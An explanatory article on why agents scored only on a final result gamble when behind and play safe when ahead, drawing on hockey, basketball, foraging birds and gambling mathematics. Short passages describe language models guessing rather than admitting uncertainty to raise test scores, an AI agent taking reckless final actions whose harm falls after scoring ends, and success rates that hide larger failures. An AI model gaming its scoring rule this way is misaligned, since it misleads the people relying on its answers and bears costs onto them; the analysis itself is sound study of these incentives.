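# Why agents scored on a final result gamble when behind and play safe when ahead

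## What it means to be scored only at the end

Risk shifting is a change in how much risk an agent, or decision-maker, takes as its position improves or worsens. The agent may be a sports team, a fund manager, a foraging bird or a computer program trained to earn a score. When the score depends only on the result at a fixed end point, an agent that is behind may do best to take a gamble that loses on average, while one that is ahead may do best to avoid risk altogether. Researchers in sports statistics, economics, animal behaviour and machine learning have studied versions of this effect, often under different names.

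Suppose an ice hockey team is one goal down with a minute to play. It can carry on as before, or it can "pull the goalie", which means replacing its goaltender with a sixth attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the odds from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). With both goaltenders in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Once a team pulls its goaltender, its own chance rises to 1.18% and its opponent's to 2.58%. Leaving the net empty for the whole minute therefore worsens the team's goal difference by about a twelfth of a goal on average. But a team gets zero points in the standings whether it loses by one goal or two. On these figures, the trailing team should pull its goaltender, because doing so raises its chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out from about 3.8% to about 6.4%.

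If the same team is one goal ahead with a minute left, another goal would add nothing to its standings points, and an empty net would raise the opponent's chance of scoring next from about 3.8% to about 14%. It should keep its goaltender in and hope neither team scores. The players and the odds are the same as before, and only the score differs. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach writing in the league's *Coaches Room* column, tells teams with a lead to avoid turnovers above all. He also warns that players who simply sit back can give the other side momentum, so playing timidly is not necessarily safe.

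### The terms

The *horizon* is the fixed moment at which the task ends and the scoring takes place. An *end-of-horizon criterion* is a scoring rule that depends only on the state the agent has reached by then. Work on sequential decisions usually splits the total reward into payments along the way and a final payment. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) defines the total this way, and in a shorter notation it reads

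$$p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_{T-1} + F(S_T).$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $p_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $F(S_T)$ is the final reward for ending in state $S_T$. Each $p_t$ may depend on the state, the action and chance. An end-of-horizon criterion sets every $p_t$ to zero, leaving only $F(S_T)$.

The incentive to gamble comes from how the final reward depends on the goal difference, not from the timing of the reward alone. If the reward were simply the goal difference, giving it at the end would be equivalent to rewarding each goal when it went in, and the agent should maximise its average goal difference throughout.

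Often that shape includes a *target*, the final score the agent must reach to count as successful. For the trailing hockey team the target is a tie, which at least takes the game to overtime. An agent is *behind* if the safe course leads on average to a result below the target, and *ahead* if it leads to a result above it. A team can therefore be behind while leading on the scoreboard. For example, a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots against an opponent that makes 55% is outscored by an average of 0.1 points per possession. If each side has twenty possessions left, a one-point lead becomes, on average, a one-point deficit.

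*Variance* is the average squared distance of results from their average, and it measures how widely they are spread. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, has the same unit as the score itself. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) equates a team's risk with the variance of its final score and gives a simple comparison. A player who makes half of his two-point shots and a third of his three-point shots averages one point per attempt either way, but the variance is 1 for the two-pointer and 2 for the three-pointer. The three-pointer is therefore a *gamble*, meaning an action whose results are more spread out than the safe action's and whose average is no better. If he made only 30% of his three-pointers, the shot would still be a gamble, with an average a tenth lower than the two-pointer's and a variance about 90% higher. If he made 40%, the three-pointer would have the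 better average, which would explain why he took it without any reference to a deadline.

Skinner advises a team that is likely to lose to accept more variance even if this lowers its average score, so the best strategy can lead to a heavier defeat on average. How much of its average score the team should give up depends on the size of its expected shortfall relative to the spread of results. The advice for the favourite is the opposite. If it must give its opponent either one certain point or a 50% chance of two, it should concede the one point, because the average is the same and an upset is less likely.

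### Taking risks without liking them

A hockey coach who empties his net when behind need not like risk. He prefers a 6.4% chance of the next goal to a 3.8% chance, as any coach would. Economists call a person *risk-averse* if they would rather have the average of a bet for certain than take the bet, *risk-seeking* if they would rather take the bet, and *risk-neutral* if they care only about the average. The trailing team is risk-neutral about success. It looks risk-seeking only to an observer who counts goals, because the chance of success is not a straight-line function of goals.

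Experimental economists have exploited this gap. *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange* (Berg, Daley and colleagues, 1986) introduced a method in which subjects earn tokens that convert into a chance of winning one fixed prize. Because they either win the prize or get nothing, cautious and reckless people both want the highest possible chance of winning. The experimenter chooses the conversion curve. Suppose the chance of winning is (tokens/2)², with a maximum of two tokens. One token for certain gives a 25% chance. A coin flip between no tokens and two has the same average but gives a 50% chance. A bet that yields two tokens 40% of the time and none otherwise is worse on average than the certain token, but it gives a 40% chance of winning, so even someone who refuses every fair bet in dollars should take it.

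People mostly take the risks that their scoring rule rewards. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) reviews choices between pairs of bets with the same average but different variance. Subjects nearly always chose the riskier bet when the scoring curve rewarded variance, and usually chose the safer one when it punished variance. The procedure worked less well on people with formed habits. In sealed-bid auctions where it should have made bidders risk-neutral, the slope of overbidding was 0.110 among people who had already played for dollars, almost the same as the 0.107 seen without the procedure. Among newcomers the slope fell to 0.054, and then to 0.007 when they came back for a second round. A scoring rule therefore determines what is optimal for an agent, but a habit learned under an earlier rule can hide the effect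 for some time.

A rival explanation does rest on a taste for risk. Abbas and Matheson's *Utility-Probability Duality* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argue that a person who has not come to terms with a loss will accept gambles he would otherwise refuse. They note that betting on long shots increases over the course of a day at the races. A bettor chasing losses looks much like a team that gambles to improve its chance of winning, but the bettor's taste for risk should persist even when every dollar won or lost counts the same.

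### Three causes that are easy to confuse

When success means hitting a target, the payoff is zero below some level and one above it. Decision analysts call this an aspiration utility function. Abbas and Matheson observe that executives who give managers a performance target are in effect asking them to act on such a function. Missing by one unit is worth the same as missing by a hundred, and overshooting earns nothing extra. An agent that is behind therefore gambles, since a wider range of outcomes improves its chance of reaching the target, and plays safe once it is ahead, when a wider range can only reduce that chance. The person who set the target may well want something else, and Abbas and Matheson note that maximising the chance of hitting it often leads managers to choices that are bad for the principal, the person they work for.

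A scoring rule can also have a step without a deadline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. This incentive to guess is the same on the first question as on the last, and the same whether the model's running score is high or low. A pass mark for the whole test, with marks deducted for wrong answers, would make the incentive depend on whether the model was ahead or behind.

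Losses that stop counting at some limit work differently. Economists speak of limited liability: the agent bears the loss up to the limit and someone else bears the rest. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that holds a budget and has to stop when the budget reaches zero, so that any loss larger than the remaining budget registers only as the loss of that budget. Nobody has given this agent a taste for risk, and its objective is nominally risk-neutral. The cut-off can still make an action with a rare disaster look like the best one available. Unlike a target, though, a loss limit leaves every extra point of gain worth having. On a final move, an agent whose budget is too large for any loss to reach the limit has no reason for special caution; it just takes the action with the best average. (With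 more moves to come, the prospect of being stopped early is a reason for caution, and it pulls against the cut-off.)

Harm that comes after the horizon never enters the score, so an agent can take reckless last actions even in a world without chance. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy problem in which an agent earns a point for jumping into a trap and is penalized for every step it then spends there. The best plan is to jump on the very last step, whether the agent is behind or ahead. Because the result of that jump is certain, calling it risk-taking obscures the problem, which is that the penalties would fall after scoring ends.

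In practice, these causes often occur together. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages a firm's returns. If the firm goes bankrupt, the agent's rewards merely stop, while the human owner may remain liable for debts that fall due later. The agent's loss is limited, and part of the cost comes after its horizon ends.

Two changes to the task help show whether an agent's reckless last move comes from a target, a limit on its losses, or harm that falls after the end and so isn't scored. The first is to remove chance. If the agent still does something destructive on its last move when every result is certain, unscored harm is the likely explanation. The second is to keep the time left fixed and move the agent from below the target to above it. If the target is responsible, the best final move changes from an option with widely spread results to a cautious one. If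 the loss limit is responsible, widely spread results only become less attractive as the budget grows. If unscored harm is responsible, the change in position makes no difference.

### What would count as seeing the pattern

When an agent is scored only at the end, the risk it should take depends on its position and the time left together. In Asness and Brown's model, a team one goal down should pull its goaltender with 5 minutes 40 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 11 minutes 40 seconds left. With eight minutes left, the team two goals down should therefore have an empty net, while the team one goal down should not. An agent does not fit this pattern if it gambles whenever it is behind, regardless of the time left, or if it takes more risks near the end regardless of the score.

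*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) describes an empirical study in which players took more risk when trailing, as they should, but also when their team had a large lead, when they should not. The data from trailing players alone would have seemed to confirm that players gamble when behind and play safe when ahead.

Biologists have looked for the same interaction in foraging animals, whose target is to avoid starvation. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an early experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. Birds short of energy preferred the varying feeder, while well-supplied birds preferred the constant one. A later refinement of the theory predicts indifference at both extremes, presumably because the choice makes little difference to an animal that is almost certain either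 to starve or to survive. Tests should therefore concentrate on the positions in between. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* acknowledges that the animal evidence is mixed. In its experiment, rats avoided variable food patches when the travel time between patches was short and were indifferent when it was long. This shift is in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the variable patches.

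Human subjects in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* came closer. They chose gambles according to their probability of "starving", which they had to work out from their reserves, the options on offer and the number of steps left. The description of the task also affected their choices. They gave less weight to the chance of ending with nothing in a casino version than to the chance of starving.

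The more demanding test is to change the scoring rule so that every point counts equally, losses included. An agent that was responding to a target or a loss limit should then stop taking gambles whose average result is no better than playing safe. Asness and Brown point out that if goal difference were what counted in hockey, no team should ever pull its goaltender. An agent that keeps gambling under this rule has a taste for risk, a habit or a faulty estimate of the odds. The trap-jumper would also behave as before, since its score already counts every point equally up to the last step.

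Failure to find the pattern is harder to interpret. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* cites an analysis in which teams pulled their goalies with an average of 1 minute 13 seconds left in the 2013–14 season and 1 minute 37 seconds left in 2021. Lambert now says it is better for a team one goal down to do so with about two and a half minutes left, which is still less than half of what Asness and Brown's admittedly simple model recommends. The gamble helps a team in the standings, but Asness and Brown suspect that coaches are judged differently. A coach who empties his net with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 faces harsh criticism, while one who waits and loses 2–1 can protect his reputation by saying that the game was close.

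## Deciding whether a single last move should be risky

Suppose an agent has one move left and needs $b$ more points to reach its target. The move will add a random number of points, $X$, with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the agent succeeds if $X$ is at least $b$. Suppose also that $X$ follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve that usually fits a total built up from many small, independent chance events. Subtracting $m$ and dividing by $s$ turns $X$ into a standard normal variable $Z$, which has average 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of success is therefore

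$$P(X \ge b) = P\left(Z \ge \frac{b-m}{s}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $z$, and the last step uses the symmetry of the curve. $\Phi$ is 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and about 98% at 2. It is about 16% at −1 and about 2% at −2.

To see what spread does on its own, keep $m$ and $b$ fixed and change only $s$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\Phi\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right) = \frac{b-m}{s^2}\;\varphi\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right),$$

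where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and is always positive. The sign therefore depends only on $b-m$. More spread raises the chance of success when the move's average is below what the agent needs, and lowers it when the average is above. In both cases the chance moves towards 50%, so spread alone can never make a trailing agent the favourite.

### The switching point

Most real gambles also have a worse average than the safe alternative, so the agent has to weigh the lower average against the wider spread. For example, a safe move might average 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, and a gamble might average 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent needs 10 points, the safe move's average is three standard deviations too low, and it succeeds 0.13% of the time. The gamble's average is only one standard deviation too low, and it succeeds 15.9% of the time. If the agent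 only has to avoid a loss, it needs 0 points, and the safe move succeeds 97.7% of the time, compared with 50% for the gamble.

| Points needed ($b$) | Safe move succeeds | Gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | almost 100% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 34.5% |
| 4.5 | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 0.13% |

Since $\Phi$ always rises, the two moves are equally good when the fractions inside it are equal:

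$$\frac{4-b}{2} = \frac{0-b}{10}, \quad\text{so}\quad 20-5b=-b \quad\text{and}\quad b=5.$$

The agent should gamble if it needs more than 5 points and play safe if it needs fewer. The safe move averages 4 points, so by the definition used so far, the agent is behind whenever it needs more than 4. If it needs between 4 and 5, it is behind but should still play safe. At $b = 4.5$, the safe move falls only half a point short on average, a quarter of its standard deviation. It scores enough points 40% of the time, while the gamble, which falls 4.5 points short on average, does so 33% of the time.

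With a safe move of average $m_1$ and standard deviation $s_1$, and a gamble of average $m_2$ and larger standard deviation $s_2$, the switching point is

$$b^* = m_1 + \frac{s_1\,(m_1-m_2)}{s_2-s_1}.$$

The second term is the width of the range in which a trailing agent should still play safe. It is zero if the gamble's average result is as good as the safe move's, or if the safe move's result is certain. For example, an agent whose safe move always scores exactly 4 points should gamble whenever it needs more than 4.

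Well past the switching point, the agent will accept a very bad average. Skinner describes the underdog's problem as a trade-off between the average and the variance of the final score, and the formula gives the rate. At $b = 10$ the safe move is three standard deviations short, so each extra point of standard deviation makes up for three points of lost average. The gamble has eight extra points of standard deviation, so it would match the safe move even if it lost 20 points on average, and the agent should prefer it at any better average. The owner of the points may disagree. Even the original gamble, which breaks even on average, has a 15.9% chance of losing 10 points or more, while the safe move almost never loses that much.

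In a game, the target usually varies too, because the opponent is still scoring. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* therefore uses the full distribution of both teams' scores. If the number of points needed is normally distributed, with average $b$ and standard deviation $t$, and is independent of the agent's own result, the formula still holds with $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$ in place of $s$. This can reverse the choice. With $t = 10$ and an average of 10 points needed, the safe move succeeds about 28% of the time and the gamble 24%, because the opponent may do badly enough for a modest result to suffice. The switching point rises from 5 to about 14. An agent should therefore gamble less readily against an erratic opponent than against a fixed target, at least if the opponent does not react.

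### Where the rule fails

The rule uses only the average and the standard deviation, which are enough to describe a normal distribution but not a skewed one. Two other moves also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. One is a long shot that gains 30 points a tenth of the time and otherwise loses 3⅓. The other is its mirror image, which gains 3⅓ points nine times in ten and otherwise loses 30. An agent that needs 10 points has a 10% chance with the long shot and none with the mirror image. An agent that needs only 3 points is ahead, since the safe move averages 4, so under the rule it should play safe, which succeeds 69% of the time. The mirror image succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent should choose it even though it is ahead and the move has a worse average, a wider spread and a 10% chance of losing 30 points.

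A ceiling on gains matters only if it is below the target. If the gamble can never pay more than 8 points, an agent that needs 10 cannot succeed by gambling, so the safe move is better, with its 0.13% chance. If the ceiling is 12, the gamble's average payoff falls by about half a point, but the agent keeps its full 15.9% chance because points above 10 don't count.

Real moves have a best possible result, so an agent can be too far behind for any available move to reach the target. Every move then has a zero chance of success, and the scoring rule gives the agent no reason to choose one over another, or to avoid a gamble, however much damage it might do. A model that uses normal curves misses this case because the curves have no upper end, so the gamble always has a slight edge for an agent that is far enough behind.

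There may also be more than one target. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, give the example of an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to breed as well. They set the value of survival at 5 and of survival with breeding at 7. A safe option that guarantees survival but never allows breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable option that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. A highly variable option that brings either breeding or starvation, with equal chances, is worth 3.5. The middle option is best, and rufous hummingbirds in one experiment preferred intermediate variance. With a single target and normally distributed results that have the same average, an intermediate spread is never best.

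### A bird that has to survive the night

Biologists reached the same formula by a different route. In 1981 Stephens published a model of a small bird in winter, which cannot feed after dark and starves if its energy reserves at dusk are too low. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The reserve at dusk is normally distributed with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the bird needs a reserve of $R$, so it survives with probability

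$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the one-move formula with $R$ in place of $b$ and $\mu$ in place of $m$. If two feeding options have the same average, the bird should choose the variable one when $\mu$ is below $R$ and the constant one when $\mu$ is above $R$. Biologists call this the energy budget rule, and the field that grew out of it is called risk-sensitive foraging.

Houston and Rosenström explain that Stephens assumed the bird picks one option and keeps to it until dusk, so a whole day of feeding counts as one move here. The rule still holds if the bird can switch during the day. They also explain that whether the bird should gamble depends on the reserve it can expect at dusk, which is its present reserve plus what it will gather in the time left. A thin bird at a rich feeding site may be comfortably ahead, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude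 from the rule that hungry animals should gamble.

The experiment on yellow-eyed juncos that Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published in 1980 was the first direct test. The same birds switched from the constant feeder to the variable one once they could no longer expect enough food for the day. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test on a related species with much the same apparatus and described the energy budgets in full.

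A junco kept at 10°C with ten hours of light needed 765 seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 in the first hour and a half, leaving 602 to find. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before supplying it at 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour, respectively, so the bird could expect 900, 585 or 270 seeds by the end of the day. Each experiment began with 24 trials in which only one of the two feeding stations had food, so that the bird could learn what each offered. The bird then chose freely in 25 trials, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference. Four birds took part in 84 experiments.

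| Seeds the bird could expect (602 needed) | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The reversal between the top and bottom rows is unusually clear for an animal experiment, but it comes from four birds. Only two of them went through both the plentiful and the scarce condition, and both had the plentiful one first.

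A deeper difficulty is that the hungry birds had almost nothing to gain from the gamble. They could expect 270 seeds, 332 short of the 602 they needed. The most variable option in that condition gave either no seeds or eight. Over the 67 or so visits it would take to collect 270 seeds, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 33, so a bird would have needed luck ten standard deviations above average to reach 602. Even that was impossible because, as Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories*, the experimenters in these early studies held the bird's hourly intake steady by making the wait after each reward proportional to its size. A dish of eight seeds therefore meant a longer wait for the next one.

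The juncos' choices match the rule's prediction, but the birds were almost certainly not responding to a real improvement in their odds. A simpler habit, such as trying the variable source whenever food comes in too slowly, would produce the same choices and might serve a wild bird well. The true threshold is also uncertain, because 602 seeds was the amount a bird needed to hold its weight, and one that ate less might still have survived the night.

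Kacelnik and Bateson also object to the waits because the variable station varied the delay as well as the amount, and animals nearly always prefer variable delays. The delays varied in every condition, so they cannot easily account for the reversal by themselves, although the waits were twice as long per seed for the hungriest birds as for the best-fed ones. Caraco and colleagues removed the problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding schedule. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds every time and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the constant four at 19°C and the gamble at 1°C, where they burned more energy, though Kacelnik and Bateson's summary table also records some indifference when the energy budget was negative.

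### How well the prediction has held up

Other species have fit the prediction less well. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies, of which 19 changed the animals' energy budget and varied the amount of food. Fourteen of the 19 found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from preferring the constant option to preferring the variable one. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true record was worse, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. According to Houston and Rosenström, a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies, and found that failures had become more common over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden argued that the early successes should not have been expected, mainly because the models assumed that animals know the odds, when in fact they have to learn them.

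Some of the failures may be only weak evidence against the rule. Lim and colleagues note that negative results come disproportionately from larger species, which can miss a day's food without much danger. A pigeon can live for long periods at three-quarters of its normal weight, so a poor day in the laboratory does not put it below any target, and the argument for gambling does not apply.

They also show that the choice quickly stops mattering away from the threshold. In one example, the bird needs a reserve of 1 and the variable option has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the average reserve is 1.1, taking the variable option instead of the constant one lowers the bird's chance of survival by about 38 percentage points. At an average of 1.5 the loss is between six and seven points, and at 2.3 it is practically zero. The top and bottom rows of the first table above show the same pattern.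 Natural selection would put little pressure on choices made that far from the threshold, so the theory is not refuted if an animal there shows no preference or the wrong one.

This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test. Far from the threshold, almost any behaviour is compatible with the theory, so a study counts as evidence only if the experimenter can show how much the choice affected the animal's chance of survival. The point also fits poorly with the theory's best-known success, because Caraco's hungry juncos showed their most consistent preference in a condition where, judging by the seed counts, their choice could hardly have affected their survival.

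The main rival explanation is based on memory. If an animal remembers large amounts less precisely than small ones, and chooses by comparing one remembered amount from each option, it will tend to prefer a constant option to a variable one with the same average and two equally likely results. But Houston and Rosenström list experiments of this kind in which pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes and people preferred the variable option, so memory cannot be the full explanation. The memory account also does not explain why an animal's energy budget should affect its choice. Kacelnik and Bateson, who were sympathetic to the account, conceded that only the foraging theory explained this.

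Houston and Rosenström think the rule is more vulnerable on the evidence than in its logic, and they look at the order in which animals make their choices. A loss leaves an animal further behind, so one that gambled because it was behind should gamble again. Monkeys and people often return to the safe option instead.

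## Working backwards when several moves remain

An agent with several moves left can gamble now, then play safe from then on if the gamble succeeds or try again if it fails. The one-move formula leaves out these later choices. *Backward induction* includes them by solving the last move first and working back to the present.

An agent plays a game in which it chooses each turn between 1 point for certain and a 25% chance of 3 points, with nothing otherwise. The second option averages 0.75 points, so it is a gamble in the sense used so far. The agent succeeds if it has reached its target when the turns run out, and points beyond the target are worth nothing.

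The calculation starts with the last turn. An agent that needs 1 point takes it and succeeds. An agent that needs 2 or 3 points must gamble, and succeeds 25% of the time. An agent that needs more than 3 points cannot succeed.

We can use these answers to find the best choice with two turns left. Suppose the agent needs 3 points. If it takes the certain point, it will need 2 more with one turn left, which gives it a 25% chance. If it gambles, it succeeds immediately 25% of the time, and otherwise it can gamble again. Its total chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 43.75%, so it should gamble. With three turns left, the same agent can reach 3 points by taking the certain point every turn.

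In general, let $P_n(b)$ be the best chance of success with $n$ turns left and $b$ points needed. Then

$$P_n(b)=\max\bigl\{P_{n-1}(b-1),\;\; 0.25\,P_{n-1}(b-3)+0.75\,P_{n-1}(b)\bigr\},$$

where $P_0(b)$ is 1 if $b$ is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. Filling in one column at a time gives the whole policy.

| Points needed | One turn left | Two turns left | Three turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, safe | 100%, either | 100%, either |
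| 2 | 25%, gamble | 100%, safe | 100%, either |
| 3 | 25%, gamble | 43.75%, gamble | 100%, safe |
| 4 | 0% | 25%, either | 43.75%, either |
| 5 | 0% | 6.25%, gamble | 29.7%, gamble |
| 6 | 0% | 6.25%, gamble | 15.6%, gamble |

In the top two rows, "either" means that the agent has a turn to spare. It can lose a gamble on that turn and still be certain of reaching the target, so the target gives it no reason to be careful until the spare turn is gone.

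An agent that needs 5 points with three turns left should gamble straight away, because that leaves time to respond to the result. If it wins, it can collect the other 2 points safely, and if it loses, it can still gamble twice more. Taking the certain point first would lower its chance of reaching 5 from 29.7% to 25%.

Gambling also lowers the agent's average score. An agent that needs 3 points with two turns left averages 1.56 points under the best policy, even if it plays safe after an early win, compared with 2 points from two safe turns.

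### Why the policy needs both the score and the clock

Suppose again that the agent needs 5 points with three turns left. If it wins its first gamble, it needs 2 points with two turns left and should play safe. If it loses the first and wins the second, it needs 2 points with one turn left and should gamble. A rule based only on the points needed prescribes the same move in both situations, and the best such rule succeeds 25% of the time.

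The best schedule that depends only on the remaining time is one gamble and two certain points, which again succeeds 25% of the time. Only a policy that uses both the score and the remaining time reaches 29.7%. A *time-aware policy* is one that has the remaining time among its inputs. Backward induction always produces such a policy if the odds are known, but a program that learns by trial and error may not find it.

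### Bold and timid play

In many games the agent also chooses how much to risk. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. A gambler has $x$ dollars and wants to leave the casino with $N$. In each round he stakes some of his money, and he wins that amount with probability $p$ or else loses it. He may play for as long as he likes.

If the gambler's chance $p$ of winning each bet is below one half, the best strategy is *bold play*, which means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. If $p$ is above one half and he must bet in whole dollars, the best strategy is *timid play*, which means staking $1 every time. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits Ross with the proof that timid play is best in this case.

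A short calculation explains both. Every dollar staked changes the gambler's money by $2p-1$ dollars on average. Suppose he plays until he has either $N$ dollars or nothing, and let $A$ be the average total that he stakes along the way, counting a dollar again each time he bets it. His average final wealth is $N$ times his chance of success, $P$, and it must also equal $x+(2p-1)A$. Therefore

$$P=\frac{x}{N}+\frac{(2p-1)\,A}{N}.$$

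In an unfavourable game the second term is negative, so he should stake as little in total as possible by making a few large bets. In a favourable game the term is positive, so he should stake as much in total as he can by making small bets, which keep him playing longer. At even odds his chance is $x/N$ whatever he does.

For example, a gambler who wants to turn $100 into $200 and wins each round 40% of the time has a 40% chance if he bets all $100 at once. If he bets $10 at a time, his chance falls to 1.7%, and with $1 bets it is practically zero.

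*How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2014) gives figures for the same task when the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet. The bold bet succeeds 60% of the time. Betting $1 at a time makes success almost certain, but takes 500 rounds on average. If he instead stakes about a tenth of his money each time, a version of the Kelly strategy, he succeeds 99.988% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average.

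Bäuerle and Bayraktar (2012), in *A Note on Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Control Problems*, prove a more general rule for scores that move continuously. An agent with no deadline that wants to avoid ruin should always choose the option with the highest ratio of average gain to variance. A bet's average gain is proportional to the stake and its variance to the square of the stake, so the ratio is highest with small stakes when the odds are good and with large stakes when they are bad.

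This ratio does not include the agent's distance from its target. If the same options are available everywhere, an agent with unlimited time should therefore take the same risk whether it is close to success or close to ruin. The bold gambler's stakes do vary, but only because he can't bet more than he has and doesn't need to bet more than it takes to reach his target. The best level of risk depends on whether the agent is behind or ahead only when there is a deadline.

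### How a deadline changes the answer

Ekhad and Zeilberger imagine that the gambler owes $N$ dollars to a loan shark who will kill him if he has not paid after $T$ rounds. If $f(i,T)$ is his best chance with $i$ dollars in hand, backward induction gives

$$f(i,T)=\max_{s}\bigl\{p\,f(i+s,\,T-1)+(1-p)\,f(i-s,\,T-1)\bigr\},$$

where the stake $s$ runs from $1 up to the smaller of $i$ and $N-i$. This is the same calculation as in the three-turn game, with more actions to compare.

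Time pressure has little effect on the advice for an unfavourable game, because bold play is already quick. Schweinsberg reports a proof that bold play stays optimal at even-money payouts when a later success counts for less. But time pressure overturns the advice for a favourable game, because a gambler who bets $1 at a time needs at least 100 rounds to turn $100 into $200, however good his odds. The best opening stakes for a gambler who wins 60% of the time are as follows.

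| Rounds allowed | Best first stake | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 60% |
| 3 | $50 | 64.8% |
| 45 | about $12 | about 91% |
| No limit | $1 | almost 100% |

With three rounds, the plan succeeds if he wins at least two of them. A counting argument gives the figure for 45 rounds. At even odds, no plan could double his money more than half the time, so no plan can succeed on more than half of the possible sequences of wins and losses. The best plan succeeds on exactly those sequences that contain more wins than losses. When he wins 60% of rounds, such sequences come up about 91% of the time. (This assumes that he can stake fractions of a dollar.)

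The Kelly bettor's 99.988% chance of success in "about 45 rounds" might therefore mislead someone with a debt to pay, because 45 rounds is an average and many runs take longer. If the debt is due after exactly 45 rounds, even the best plan fails about 9% of the time.

Each of these favourable bets has a better average result than keeping the money, so none is a gamble in the strict sense. The deadline still makes the gambler take larger risks than he would with more time.

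In an unfavourable game with a maximum stake, the obvious version of bold play is to bet the maximum, or whatever the gambler has or needs if that is less. According to Schweinsberg, Wilkins showed that this is optimal if the maximum is exactly a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on of the goal. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth found that it can be suboptimal at other limits when the odds are bad enough.

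Suppose the goal is $100, the maximum stake is $30 and the gambler has $49. If he bets $30 and loses, he has $19. Three wins in a row would then take him to $38, $68 and $98, leaving him $2 short. If he bets $29 instead and loses, three wins take him from $20 to $40, $70 and $100. If he wins the first bet, he needs one more win either way. When each win is unlikely enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win after a loss outweighs any other difference between the two bets, so $29 is the better bet.

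Schweinsberg proved that bold play is also not optimal at any unfavourable win probability if the maximum stake is an irrational fraction of the goal. Casinos don't set such limits, but the result shows how easily the simple rule can fail. When there is a deadline, running the backward calculation over the permitted stakes is safer than assuming the largest one is best.

### Choosing only how much the score varies

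The mathematics is simpler if the score moves continuously and the agent controls only its *volatility*, the rate at which its possible results spread out. John McNamara solved this problem in 1983, and biologists have used it to study an animal that can switch between two kinds of prey. *Optimal State Equation for the Control of a Diffusion* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) restates his solution and derives the success probabilities. If the score doesn't rise or fall on average at any volatility, the agent should use the highest volatility when the score is below the target and the lowest when it is above.

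Suppose it starts exactly at the target. Let $s_1$ be the low volatility and $s_2$ the high one. Measure distances above the target in units of $s_1$ and distances below it in units of $s_2$. In these units the score wanders equally fast on both sides, so at the end it is on average the same number of units away, $d$, whether it finishes above or below. In points, successes finish $d s_1$ above the target on average, and failures finish $d s_2$ below it. The agent's choices can't change the average score, so the two sides must balance:

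$$P\,d\,s_1=(1-P)\,d\,s_2,\quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}.$$

If the high volatility is three times the low one, the agent succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% at any constant volatility.

The average score is the same in both cases, because the average failure now misses the target by three times as much as the average success exceeds it. For example, with volatilities of 1 and 3 points and 100 units of time, successes finish about 8 points above the target and failures about 24 points below. The agent now fails less often but by larger margins, so someone who looks only at the success rate would wrongly conclude that it had become much better at the task.

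Switching can also give an agent that starts behind a better than 50% chance of finishing at or above the target, which extra spread alone can't do in a single move. Suppose the agent starts 10 points below the target, with the same volatilities and the same 100 units of time. It uses the high volatility until it reaches the target, which it has about a 74% chance of doing in time. From there it has a 75% chance of finishing at or above the target, so its overall chance is about 55%. If it had to keep the high volatility until the end, its chance would be 37%.

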